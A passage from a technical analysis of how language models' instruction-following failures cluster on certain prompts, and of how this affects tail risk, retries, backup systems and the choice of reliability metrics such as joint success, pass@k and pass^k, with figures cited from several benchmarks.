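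Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, summarizes the tail as the average loss in a given worst share of cases. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) defines it for bank portfolios. For prompts, we calculate it as the average number of violations among, for example, the 1% of prompts with the most violations. The table gives the results for several shares.

| Share of prompts | Average violations, even system | Average violations, clustered system |
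|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Worst 5% | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Worst 10% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Worst 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row is the same for both systems because the worst half includes every failing prompt.

Many prompts have the same number of violations, so the cutoff usually falls inside a tied group. In the clustered system, 0.55% of prompts have eight or more violations and another 1.17% have exactly seven. Acerbi and Tasche's definition counts only enough of the tied group to fill the chosen 1%, so prompts with seven violations make up the remaining 0.45%. Counting all of them would extend the average to the worst 1.7% of prompts and lower it from 7.7 violations to 7.4.

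Banks have also used *value at risk*, which is the smallest loss among a chosen percentage of the worst cases. Acerbi and Tasche object that it ignores the size of losses beyond that threshold. For example, among each system's worst 20% of prompts, the smallest number of violations is one in the even system and zero in the clustered system, so the clustered system looks better by value at risk. But the clustered system averages 2.5 violations in that group, compared with 1.5 for the even system.

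Even the pass rate and φ together don't determine how bad the worst failures are. The beta-binomial model has the same pass rate and φ (0.47) as the clustered system, but it breaks all ten constraints on 0.47% of prompts, compared with 0.01% for the clustered system. The worst 1% of prompts average 9.5 violations in the beta-binomial model and 7.7 in the clustered system. Some prompts in the beta-binomial model are so hard that nearly every constraint fails, whereas the clustered system's hard prompts still pass half of their constraints on average.

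### How harm grows with the number of violations

The table compares three ways harm could depend on the number of violations. In each case, a single violation does one unit of harm. The first and last rows are the two extremes for ten constraints that each pass 95% of the time.

| How the violations fall | Any violation spoils the response | Harm proportional to the count | Harm grows as the square of the count |
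|---|---|---|---|
| At most one per prompt | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Even system | 0.401 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Clustered system | 0.100 | 0.5 | 2.750 |
| All ten on each failing prompt | 0.050 | 0.5 | 5.000 |

The first column applies when a program rejects any response with at least one violation. Clustering then helps, because the harm equals the share of prompts that fail. The second column applies when someone repairs each violation separately and every repair takes the same time. Clustering then doesn't change the total work.

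In the third column, harm is the square of the number of violations, so two violations do four times as much harm as one, and five do 25 times as much. This could describe a report whose reader loses trust faster with each further mistake. The clustered system does almost four times as much harm on average as the even one. The average harm equals the variance of the number of violations plus the square of its average, which is 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725 for the even system and 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75 for the clustered one. This variance depends only on the pass rates and the correlations between pairs, so the beta-binomial model with the same φ also scores 2.75, despite its worse tail.

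Suppose every flawed response does a fixed amount of harm, such as a lost sale, plus additional harm that grows as the square of the number of violations. The clustered system is then better only if the fixed harm is more than about 6.7 times the additional harm from a single violation.

The risk formula from Rabanser and colleagues is close to the first column. When a task has several violations, they count only the most harmful one, so an extra violation never adds more risk to a response that already has one than to a clean response. If every violation did medium harm, the even system's risk would be 0.20 and the clustered system's 0.05, though both make the same number of mistakes. This scoring suits cases where the worst violation determines the outcome, but not cases where the harm from each violation adds up.

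### The general result

For two constraints, a covariance of c adds c to the share of prompts that break both and takes c from each of the shares that break only one. If a clean response does no harm, the average harm therefore changes by

c × (harm from both violations together − harm from the first alone − harm from the second alone)

Clustering the same number of violations into fewer responses increases total harm if two violations in one response do more harm than they would in separate responses, and reduces it if they do less.

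A harm function with this property for any number of constraints is called *supermodular*. A violation adds at least as much harm when other constraints are already broken as when they aren't. The constraints don't have to be equally important. If harm depends only on the number of violations, it is supermodular when it is *convex*, meaning that each further violation adds at least as much harm as the one before. For example, the square of the number of violations is convex, but a harm that is the same for one or more violations isn't, because only the first violation adds to it.

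Côté and Wang (2025), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, review how statisticians use such functions to compare distributions. One count is larger than another in *convex order* if its average harm is at least as high for every convex harm function. For violation counts, it is enough to check that the two averages are equal and that the larger count has at least as high an average excess over every threshold, where the excess is the number of violations beyond the threshold. This is enough because any convex function of a count is a straight line plus non-negative multiples of these excesses. For example, the square of a count equals the count plus twice the sum of its excesses over 1, 2, 3 and so on.

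The clustered system passes this test against the even one. Beyond the first violation on each prompt, it averages 0.400 violations and the even system averages 0.099. Beyond the second, the figures are 0.301 and 0.013. The threshold of one is also directly linked to joint success:

joint success rate = 1 − average violations + average violations beyond the first

The share of prompts that pass every constraint equals 1 minus the average number of violations per prompt, plus the average number of violations beyond a prompt's first. That is 1 − 0.5 + 0.099, or 59.9%, for the even system and 1 − 0.5 + 0.400, or 90.0%, for the clustered system. When the average number of violations is fixed, this share can rise only if prompts that already have one violation get more.

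Côté and Wang also discuss the worst case, in which failures overlap completely. For given pass rates, complete overlap makes the number of failures largest in convex order, whatever causes them. The last row of the table above shows this case for ten constraints with equal pass rates. Complete overlap gives the highest joint success rate, but it also gives the highest expected harm whenever harm is a convex function of the number of failures.

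Comparing two systems that lie between the extremes takes more assumptions. Ansari and Lütkebohmert (2024), in *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk*, prove a result about banks whose borrowers may default together in a bad economy. We can treat each borrower as a constraint, each default as a violation and the state of the economy as the difficulty of a prompt. The second system's total loss is then larger in convex order than the first system's if four conditions hold:

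1. Each constraint has the same pass rate in both systems.
2. Constraints pass or fail independently among prompts of equal difficulty.
3. No constraint is easier to pass on a harder prompt.
4. For each constraint, the easiest prompts account for no more of the failures in the second system than in the first, whatever share of prompts we count as the easiest.

The two invented systems meet all four. For example, the easiest 90% of prompts account for 90% of the even system's failures and none of the clustered system's. The theorem also holds when each violation has its own loss, as long as these losses add up to the total loss and harm is a convex function of that total.

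The result also explains why the clustered system's average is at least as high as the other system's in every row of the conditional value at risk table. *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) notes that conditional value at risk preserves convex order, so it can't be lower for a count that is larger in that order.

Real prompts can violate the third condition. In the earlier example, where five constraints were hard on exactly the prompts where the other five were easy, the average squared count is 10.7, but it would be 11.1 if the failures were independent. Ansari and Lütkebohmert show that rearranging the difficulties so that every constraint is hard on the same prompts gives an upper limit on convex harm. In this example, that rearrangement raises the average squared count to 14.7.

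Positive correlation between every pair of constraints isn't enough either, as the earlier pattern with three constraints shows. Its average squared number of violations is 3.06, slightly above the 3.00 for independent failures, but it averages only 0.58 violations beyond the first, compared with 0.625 under independence. So average harm can be higher or lower than under independence, depending on which convex function measures it. This can't happen with only two constraints. *Comparison results for positive supermodular dependent Markov tree distributions* (2024) notes that the usual ways of ranking dependence agree in that case.

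Two clustered systems may also have no overall ranking. The beta-binomial model with φ = 0.47 has a worse tail than the clustered system but fewer violations beyond the first, because its joint success rate is only 85.6%. A developer choosing between them would have to decide how harm grows with the number of violations.

### Success on hard prompts

The clustered system passes all ten constraints on its hard prompts with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The even system passes all ten on 59.9% of the same prompts. A customer who sends only hard prompts would almost never get a response that meets every constraint from the clustered system, even though its average joint success rate is 90%.

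The worst result for any type of prompt is a useful measure of reliability only if the types are defined by something known before the model responds, such as length or topic. If a developer instead labels prompts as hard because the model failed them, 40% of the even system's prompts appear hard, although all of its prompts are equally difficult.

Small test sets also contain few hard prompts. A test of 100 prompts would include about ten of the clustered system's hard ones, and the system would probably pass none of them. Its true success rate on hard prompts could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Including more hard prompts gives a better estimate, as long as the developer then weights the results to match the mix of prompts users send.

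The comparison between the systems also changes if users start sending more hard prompts. The table assumes that the systems themselves stay the same.

| Share of hard prompts | Joint success rate | Average violations | Average squared violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered system, 10% | 90.0% | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Clustered system, 20% | 80.0% | 1.0 | 5.50 |
| Clustered system, 30% | 70.0% | 1.5 | 8.25 |
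| Clustered system, 40% | 60.0% | 2.0 | 11.00 |
| Even system, any share | 59.9% | 0.5 | 0.725 |

The clustered system has a higher joint success rate than the even system until about 40% of prompts are hard. If harm is proportional to the number of violations, the clustered system is worse once more than 10% of prompts are hard. If harm grows as the square of that number, it is better only when fewer than 2.6% of prompts are hard. When 30% of prompts are hard, a developer who tracks only joint success could therefore conclude that the clustered system is better, even though it gives users three times as many violations.

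As the share of hard prompts rises from 10% to 30%, joint success falls, but its excess over the product of the individual pass rates grows from 30 to 50 percentage points. The software fault described earlier showed the same pattern.

Tests of real models show a similar reversal when the mix of tasks changes. Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 met every constraint on 76.5% of their tasks about content and manner, but on only 31.5% of those with format rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.9% and 48.4%. If a customer's requests mixed these two kinds of task, Claude would have the higher overall pass rate when fewer than about 18% were format tasks, and Gemini would when more were.

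The exact crossover is uncertain, because Claude helped create the content tasks and was one of their three judges. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, the crossover falls to about 9%. Either way, a developer can't tell from a single average which model is better for a different mix of requests.

### When one violation makes another worse

Some constraints exist to limit the damage from breaking others. For example, a prompt might require every figure in a report to be correct and to have a source, so that readers can check it. A wrong figure is easy to correct if it has a source, and a missing source does little harm if the figure is right, but a wrong figure without a source is more likely to mislead someone.

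If harm occurs only when two particular constraints both fail, the clustered system is ten times worse than the even one, because it breaks both on 2.5% of prompts rather than 0.25%. The total number of violations would not show this difference, because each constraint fails equally often in both systems.

Rabanser and colleagues ran customer-service tests in which agents had to verify a customer's identity and avoid unauthorized changes to bookings. Breaking both rules can be much worse than breaking either one, because the identity check is there to stop a stranger from changing someone else's booking. Counting only the more harmful violation would leave out the extra harm, unless the judge had already included it in that violation's rating.

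Developers often have a second agent check the first one's work, but both may fail on the same tasks. When two agents in Bhardwaj and colleagues' handoff experiment used the same language model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. If they had failed independently at the reported rate of 39% each, this share would have been 24%. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that a reviewer that uses the same model as the writer may share its blind spots. In their experiment, the second agent continued the first one's work instead of reviewing it, so the 90% figure may not apply to reviewers.

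Several violations can also do less harm than one, because a reader is more likely to notice at least one of them. Suppose the reader spots each violation with the same probability, independently of the others, and discards the response after spotting any. A flawed response then does harm only if the reader misses every violation in it. The table gives the results for the two systems.

| Chance of spotting each violation | Missed flawed responses, even | Missed flawed responses, clustered | Squared harm, even | Squared harm, clustered |
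|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.1% | 10.0% | 0.725 | 2.750 |
| 30% | 26.1% | 2.0% | 0.403 | 0.381 |
| 50% | 17.8% | 0.6% | 0.245 | 0.075 |

If no reader checks the responses, the clustered system does almost four times as much squared harm as the even system. But if a reader spots at least 29% of violations, the clustered system does less harm, because a response with five violations rarely gets past the reader.

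This calculation may be too favorable to clustered failures. If a response breaks several constraints because it is based on a misreading of the request, a reader who misreads the request the same way could miss every violation. The advantage of clustering is larger when the failure is obvious. A short program can detect an empty response before anyone relies on it, and refusals are also easy to notice.

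How much this helps depends on whether anyone checks the response before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts on its own. They prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. The clustered system also succeeds 90% of the time, and its failures would be predictable if a developer could recognize hard prompts in advance. The developer could then send those prompts to a person.

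Asking the agent how confident it is may not be enough to find those prompts. Rabanser and colleagues had agents based on 15 models rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings were closer to their actual success rates. But on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and file handling, recent models were not noticeably better at rating their successes higher than their failures, and some were worse. On the customer-service tasks, they were generally better at this. A developer would therefore need to test whether confidence identifies the hard prompts in the intended application before using it to decide which ones a person should handle.

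## Do retries and backups still help when failures cluster?

When a response fails, a developer can ask the same model again or ask a different one. The prompt succeeds if any attempt meets every constraint. Clustering raises the share of first attempts that meet every constraint, but retries add little if the same prompts keep failing.

### When all parts must work, and when one is enough

In engineering, a *series* system works only if every part works, while a *redundant* system needs just one working part. The constraints in one response form a series system. Several attempts at the same prompt form a redundant system, as long as a checker can pick out a good response.

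Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that positive correlation makes a series of two parts more reliable and a redundant pair less reliable, because it raises the chance that both parts work and the chance that both fail by the same amount, the covariance. The table shows this effect in the 6,000 missions of their handoff test in which both agents ran the same language model. The first agent failed on 39.4% of these missions and the second on 37.2%.

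| What the system needs | Measured success | Success if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed (series) | 59.7% | 38.1% |
| At least one agent succeeds (redundant) | 63.7% | 85.4% |

The second row is hypothetical, because the second agent continued the first one's work and could inherit its mistakes. But agents that worked separately also tended to fail together. In a test with three such agents, two that ran the same model both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one of them failed. Even when two agents ran models from different vendors, the odds of one failing were about 18 times as high if the other had failed.

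Using a different model for one agent weakened this link, but it made no consistent difference whether that model came from the same vendor or another one. The experiment tested only one replacement model from the same vendor and one from another.

A majority vote among three agents provides some redundancy because it tolerates one failure. If each agent fails 39% of the time independently, the vote fails 33.8% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that the vote fails about 37% of the time when failures are as strongly correlated as in their tests, so it improves on a single agent by about 2 percentage points instead of 5. The exact figure depends on how often all three agents fail together.

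Bhardwaj and colleagues sometimes confuse chains with backups. In one hypothesis, they call the product of the success rates "anti-conservative" for a two-agent chain because the chain succeeds more often than the product predicts. That makes the product too cautious. Multiplication is too optimistic for backups, when a developer multiplies failure rates to estimate how often a system and its backup will both fail.

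### What a reliability certificate guarantees

The same paper offers a certificate for chains of agents, a lower limit on their joint success rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. The certificate holds however the agents' failures are related, as long as the missions are independent draws from the same mix.

If a developer has run the whole chain, the certificate is the measured joint success rate minus a margin for chance. Otherwise, the developer measures how often each agent and each group of agents succeeds, and puts a margin of error around each rate. Linear programming, an optimization method, then gives the lowest joint success rate possible under any pattern of failures that fits these ranges. This method produced the 41.2% minimum given earlier for four agents, although all four succeeded on 53.3% of the 717 missions.

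Fitting a model of the correlation can raise the lower limit on joint success, but that limit may be wrong. In one simulation, three components had a true joint success rate of 33.0%. A standard model with the same individual and pairwise success rates estimated it at 39.2%. The model's lower limit should have been at or below the true rate in 95% of trials, but it was in only 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000. The limit did worse with more data because the margin narrowed around the wrong value. Beta-binomial estimates of joint success would carry the same risk if a developer treated them as guarantees.

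The certificate applies only to one mix of missions, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents, so a model update invalidates it. It also covers only joint success, so a high limit doesn't show that a backup will work.

A second certificate uses the result of the whole system, so it can cover redundant systems too. The developer keeps a running score that rises after each success and falls after each failure, and certifies the system once the score reaches 20 times its starting value. If the system's chance of success on each mission never exceeds the target rate, whatever happened on earlier missions, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high. The developer can therefore check the score after every mission without increasing the risk of a false certificate.

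### Correlation between constraints and between attempts

Failures can be correlated across constraints within a response and across attempts at the same prompt. Consistent differences in prompt difficulty usually produce both correlations, but either can occur alone.

In the clustered system, the same 10% of prompts are hard on every attempt. Suppose instead that every response, whatever the prompt, has a 10% chance of being a bad one that passes each constraint only half the time. The constraints are just as strongly correlated, but a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

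The opposite change to the even system would make each constraint always fail on its own random 5% of prompts and always pass on the rest. The constraints would still be independent of each other, but retrying would never help.

The table compares these variants with the original systems. It assumes a perfect checker and a fresh random draw for each attempt.

| System | φ between constraints | One attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
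|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 0 | 59.9% | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Even system with permanent failures | 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Clustered system | 0.47 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Clustered system with random bad responses | 0.47 | 90.0% | 99.999% | 59.1% |

The even system's pass rate starts 30 percentage points below the clustered system's, but is higher by the third attempt and ends 9 points above it. If the developer stops retrying each prompt once it passes, the even system uses about 650 retries per 1,000 prompts, and 391 more prompts pass as a result. The clustered system uses about 400 retries to gain fewer than one extra pass, because each attempt at a hard prompt has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. It would take about 2,300 attempts per prompt to match the even system's 99.0%.

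If a user sends the same request every day and needs it to work every time, the ranking reverses. The clustered system succeeds on all five attempts for 90.0% of prompts, compared with 7.7% for the even system.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers call the last two columns of the table pass@5 and pass^5. In these names, k is the number of attempts, not the number of constraints. For a prompt on which each attempt succeeds with probability s, the two measures are

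pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

and a benchmark averages each one over its prompts.

Researchers used pass@k in 2019 to score programs generated from pseudocode, and OpenAI made it standard in 2021 with HumanEval, a set of Python problems for testing language models. The company Sierra introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, to measure whether an agent handles the same request correctly every time.

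In practice, researchers don't know s and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, give the usual formula for pass@k. If c of n attempts succeeded, pass@k is the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random without repeats, include at least one success:

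pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. The matching formula for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). If five of ten attempts succeed, then of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, one has no successes and one has only successes. So pass@5 is 99.6% and pass^5 is 0.4%.

For a given average success rate, differences in success rate between prompts lower pass@k and raise pass^k. This follows from Jensen's inequality, as it did for constraints, because sᵏ and (1 − s)ᵏ both curve upwards as functions of a prompt's success rate s.

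The effect can be large. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) studied 16 models on 99 coding problems, with five runs per problem. Raising each model's average pass rate to the fifth power misestimated pass^5 by about 34 percentage points on average. A beta-binomial model fitted to just two of the runs was wrong by 2.3 points, although those two runs were among the five it was predicting. Both beta-binomial parameters were far below 1, which means that most problems either passed almost every time or failed almost every time.

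### A test with five attempts

Vasileva tested retries on three models. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a prompt passed if any of the five responses met all its constraints. The table gives the largest improvement over a single attempt, in percentage points.

| Model | Measured gain | Gain if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 | 54 |
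| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 | 51 |

The models kept failing on the same prompts, even though almost all of the five responses to each prompt were different.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between attempts. If a single attempt succeeds about 33% of the time, five independent attempts would raise the success rate to 87%. That gain of 53.5 points is the most that five independent attempts can add at any starting rate. From the same starting rate, a gain of 22 points raises success to 55%. In the beta-binomial model, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between attempts, far above the average φ of 0.067 between constraints.

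Vasileva concludes that constraints fail almost independently within a response, while the same prompts tend to fail on every attempt. The even system with permanent failures shows that both claims can be true together, and this is possible even when no failure is permanent. Suppose half of all prompts have two easy constraints that each pass 90% of the time, and the other half have two hard ones that each pass 10% of the time. For any given prompt, all constraints and attempts are independent. A single attempt succeeds on 41% of prompts, so a developer who ignored the difference between prompts would expect at least one of five attempts to succeed on 93% of them. The actual figure is 52%, because retries rarely succeed on the hard prompts.

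In this example, φ is zero for both pairs of constraints. Vasileva also calculated φ separately for each pair, so it doesn't reflect differences in difficulty between pairs. Those differences still reduce the benefit of retries, so some of the measured shortfall could come from which constraints each prompt contains. Predicting the gain separately for each combination of constraints would show how much of the shortfall this explains.

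The claims would conflict if the repeated failures came mainly from prompts that make every constraint harder, because failures on different constraints would then be strongly correlated too. The cross-run comparison described earlier could test this. If results on different attempts correlate strongly for the same constraint but not for different constraints, the difficulty is specific to individual constraints.

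Retries also need a temperature above the zero used in the main tests to produce different responses. If the higher temperature makes each attempt less accurate, a prediction based on the original success rate will be too high, even if the attempts are independent.

Another way to retry is to ask the model to check and revise its first response. In Vasileva's tests, this raised joint success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for Claude 4.7 Opus.

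### Backups written by different people

Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. To protect critical systems from programming errors, they could have separate teams each write a version of the same program, then run the versions side by side. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) developed a theory of how often such versions fail together.

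Their explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. If θ (theta) is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, the earlier argument about prompt difficulty applies with θ in place of q:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Even if teams write their programs in complete isolation, the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard. This extra overlap makes backups less effective.

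Eckhardt and Lee also give a condition for when several versions are better than one. An invented example shows how a majority vote can fail more often than a single version. Suppose 15% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on these two thirds of the time and never fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 10% of all inputs. On the hard inputs, at least two of three versions fail 74% of the time, so the vote fails on 11.1% of all inputs. If each version instead had the same 10% chance of failing on every input, the vote would fail on only 2.8%.

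John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independently written programs in 1986. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on one million test inputs. Individually, the versions were very reliable, failing on about 0.07% of inputs on average. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently.

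*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to versions developed by different methods and shows that this diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. Each method has its own θ for each input, so the covariance of the two θs replaces the variance in the formula. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

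A backup for the clustered system therefore works best if it has different hard prompts. If a second clustered system has hard prompts unrelated to the first one's, and each system makes one attempt, at least one succeeds on 99.0% of prompts, the same rate the even system reaches with five attempts. The figure is 95.0% if the two systems share half of their hard prompts, and it stays at 90.0% if they share all of them.

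### When the checker makes mistakes

A developer gets the full benefit of retries only if the checker can recognize a correct response. Yang and colleagues tested this with Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Nine models each wrote ten designs for each of 156 benchmark problems. On average, at least one of the ten was correct for 71.3% of problems, compared with 54.0% for a single attempt. The researchers' selection system chose a correct design for 65.1%. For GPT-5, the system's success rate was 84.0%, lower than the 85.9% for a single attempt, even though a perfect checker would have reached 92.3%.

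The system combines two ways of choosing a design. One runs the candidates on automatically generated tests, and the other asks a language model to judge the code without seeing the test results. Yang and colleagues compared them on problems with at least one correct candidate and one incorrect one. Both methods chose an incorrect design for the same problem in 16.1% of cases. If their errors were independent, this would have happened in 9.4% of cases. The ratio between these two rates was almost the same on a second benchmark.

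Both methods may fail together because an ambiguous specification leads them to the same misreading. Joint errors were more than twice as common for circuits whose output depends on earlier inputs, and specifications for these circuits often leave details unstated. The methods also use the same fine-tuned model, so they may share its weaknesses. But as Yang and colleagues point out, some problems are hard for both methods, which would produce the same pattern even without a shared misreading.

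Retries also give an imperfect checker more chances to accept a flawed response. The table shows results for the two invented systems if the checker accepts every correct response and a random 10% of flawed ones, and the developer stops at the first accepted response.

| System and attempts | Correct response accepted | Flawed response accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, one attempt | 59.9% | 4.0% | 36.1% |
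| Even, up to five | 93.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Clustered, one attempt | 90.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Clustered, up to five | 90.0% | 4.1% | 5.9% |

Retries help the even system satisfy every constraint on many more prompts, though a few more flawed responses reach users. They help the clustered system on almost no prompts and quadruple the number of flawed responses that reach users, each with about five violations. Since the clustered system never fails on its easy prompts, a single rejection identifies a hard one. A developer would do better to send that prompt to a different model or a person than to retry the same system.

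## Which reliability metric should be reported?

The even system and the clustered system break the same number of constraints, but which one scores better depends on the metric. The table shows the results of the earlier calculations.

| Metric | Even system | Clustered system | Better score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-level pass rate | 95% | 95% | Equal | Which prompts the failures fall on |
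| Joint success rate | 59.9% | 90.0% | Clustered | How many constraints a failing response breaks |
| Average severity | 1.25 | 5.0 | Even | How many responses fail |
| Prompts with five or more violations | 0.006% | 6.2% | Even | Failures with fewer violations |
| Average violations, worst 1% of prompts | 3.1 | 7.7 | Even | The other 99% of prompts |
| Joint success on hard prompts | 59.9% | 0.1% | Even | How common hard prompts are |
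| All five attempts succeed | 7.7% | 90.0% | Clustered | Prompts that succeed only sometimes |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 99.0% | 90.0% | Even | Whether a checker can find the good attempt |

The even system scores better on five of the eight metrics, but that count means little because three of the five measure the same weakness in the clustered system, whose bad responses break many constraints.

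Average severity is easy to misread because it can improve when a system gets worse. Suppose the clustered system also broke one constraint on another 10% of prompts. Its average severity would fall from 5.0 to 3.0, even though the system would fail twice as many prompts as before.

Averages over all prompts also don't show which users get the failures. The clustered system's hard prompts might be spread across all users, or they might be all the prompts written in one language. The first five rows of the table would be the same either way, but in the second case people who write in that language would almost never get a response that meets every constraint.

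### When the two rates rank models differently

Joint success and constraint-level pass rate, the two most common metrics, can rank real models in opposite orders. In Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint on 39.4% of prompts and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 24.1%. But Pro met only 42.1% of individual constraints, compared with 56.6% for Flash-Lite. Among the 15 models, Pro ranked third by joint success and eleventh by constraint-level pass rate.

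A small gap between a model's joint success rate and its constraint-level rate could mean that the model is good at combining constraints, or that its constraints tend to fail together. For example, a model that meets every constraint on 40% of prompts and none on the rest scores 40% on both rates. Pro's rates are only 2.7 points apart. Vasileva attributes this small gap to Pro's missing answer tags, which could make many constraints fail at once.

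As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did much worse on long prompts, the gap is also small because those prompts count for more in the constraint-level rate.

| Constraints per prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 53.8% |
| 12 | 17.9% | 42.4% |

The prompts average about five constraints. If every prompt had the same weight, Pro's constraint-level rate would be roughly 50% or higher, so the gap would be at least 10 points instead of 2.7.

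With three constraints, Pro is ahead on both metrics, because it met all three on at least half of the prompts and Flash-Lite did so on fewer than half. A developer whose prompts have eight constraints might still choose Flash-Lite if a person repairs the responses. The developer couldn't tell from either overall rate that the choice depends on the number of constraints.

A target is just as ambiguous without a stated metric. Vasileva suggests that GPT-5.5 can meet a 90% target with up to about six constraints, but on prompts with six it met only 85.8% of individual constraints, and its joint success rate can't be higher than that.

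Combining the two rates doesn't solve the problem. Vasileva tried their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which puts Pro fourth and Flash-Lite fifth. A small gap between the rates raises this mean even when all-or-nothing failure is what makes the gap small, and Vasileva concludes that the mean mostly exposes the problem with the tags.

Vasileva also uses a Rasch model to defend the ranking by joint success. The Rasch model estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each prompt, and ranking the language models by estimated ability gave exactly the same order. But when all the language models answer the same prompts, the ability estimates depend only on how many prompts each one passed. The two rankings therefore have to match, so their agreement is not evidence that joint success is the right metric.

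### How current benchmarks choose

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) also reports both rates. Its 600 prompts require structured output, with constraints nested up to three levels deep. For example, one requires a news brief in the JSON data format, with a headline of at most 60 characters and a list of three items of at most 15 words each. If the response isn't valid JSON, the checker marks every constraint nested inside it as failed.

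Gemini 3 Flash had a joint success rate of 33.2% on this benchmark and a constraint-level rate of 24.1%. The joint rate could not be the higher of the two if all prompts had the same number of constraints. Mao and Chen attribute this result to failures of the outer structure, which cause everything nested inside to fail too. Such failures bring the two rates closer together, but the results at each depth show that they can't push the joint rate above the constraint-level rate by themselves.

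| Depth of nesting | Joint success, Gemini 3 Flash | Constraint-level rate, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.7% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 7.9% |

The constraint-level rate is higher than the joint success rate at every depth. It is lower overall because deeper prompts, on which the model does worst, contain more constraints and therefore dominate the constraint-level average. If each depth had equal weight, that average would be 38.2%, five points above joint success.

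Nested failures explain why Gemini 3 Flash ranks third of seven models by joint success and sixth by constraint-level rate. At the greatest depth, its failing responses met about 2% of their constraints. DeepSeek-R1 met 31.4% of constraints at that depth, but met all of them on only 2.7% of prompts.

Reporting both rates separately for each number of constraints avoids the weighting problem. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) does this for MultiCodeIF, a set of 2,021 programming tasks, where the rates are called soft and hard satisfaction rate. On data-structure tasks with four constraints, GPT-4o met 42.4% of the constraints and passed 18.8% of the tasks. A reader can then compare the 18.8% with the roughly 3.2% (0.424⁴) expected if the constraints were met independently. Some of the excess could arise because some tasks have harder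 constraints than others.

Reliability across different wordings needs another metric. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval, a widely used benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that programs can check. The extended version, IFEval++, has ten similar prompts for each original. Some rephrase the request, some add a harmless extra constraint, and others change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. Under the paper's metric, reliable@10, a model passes a case only if it passes all ten prompts.

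GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only about 78% of the sets. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten in 66% of sets, so its failures appear to cluster on certain requests. The choice of metric also affects how models rank. Gemma 3 27B was 17th of 46 models by IFEval accuracy but 7th by reliable@10.

A model can fail one of the ten versions because of the wording or by chance. Running one wording ten times would measure the effect of chance alone. The even system would pass all ten versions only 0.6% of the time, even if wording made no difference. The clustered system would pass all ten 90% of the time if every version of a request were equally hard, but only 35% if each version had an independent 10% chance of being hard.

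### Matching the metric to the use

If a single violation makes a response useless, as when a program rejects a configuration file that contains any error, joint success is the right main metric, and the system whose failures cluster is better.

When a person repairs flawed responses, the time needed depends on how the violations are distributed. Suppose a program flags the flawed responses, and an editor takes two minutes to read each one and another minute to fix each violation. The even system then requires an average of 1.3 minutes of editing per prompt and the clustered system 0.7, because the editor reads far fewer responses. If the editor has to rewrite any response with five or more violations, the clustered system still requires less time as long as a rewrite takes less than about 16 minutes.

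Partial credit for near misses may reflect how long a response takes to fix. Vasileva gives a 48-word response a score of 0.96 if the prompt asked for exactly 50 words. But such scores are a poor guide to how often a response is usable without edits. When prompts required every word to be different, models averaged 78.6% in partial credit but met the constraint only 28.4% of the time.

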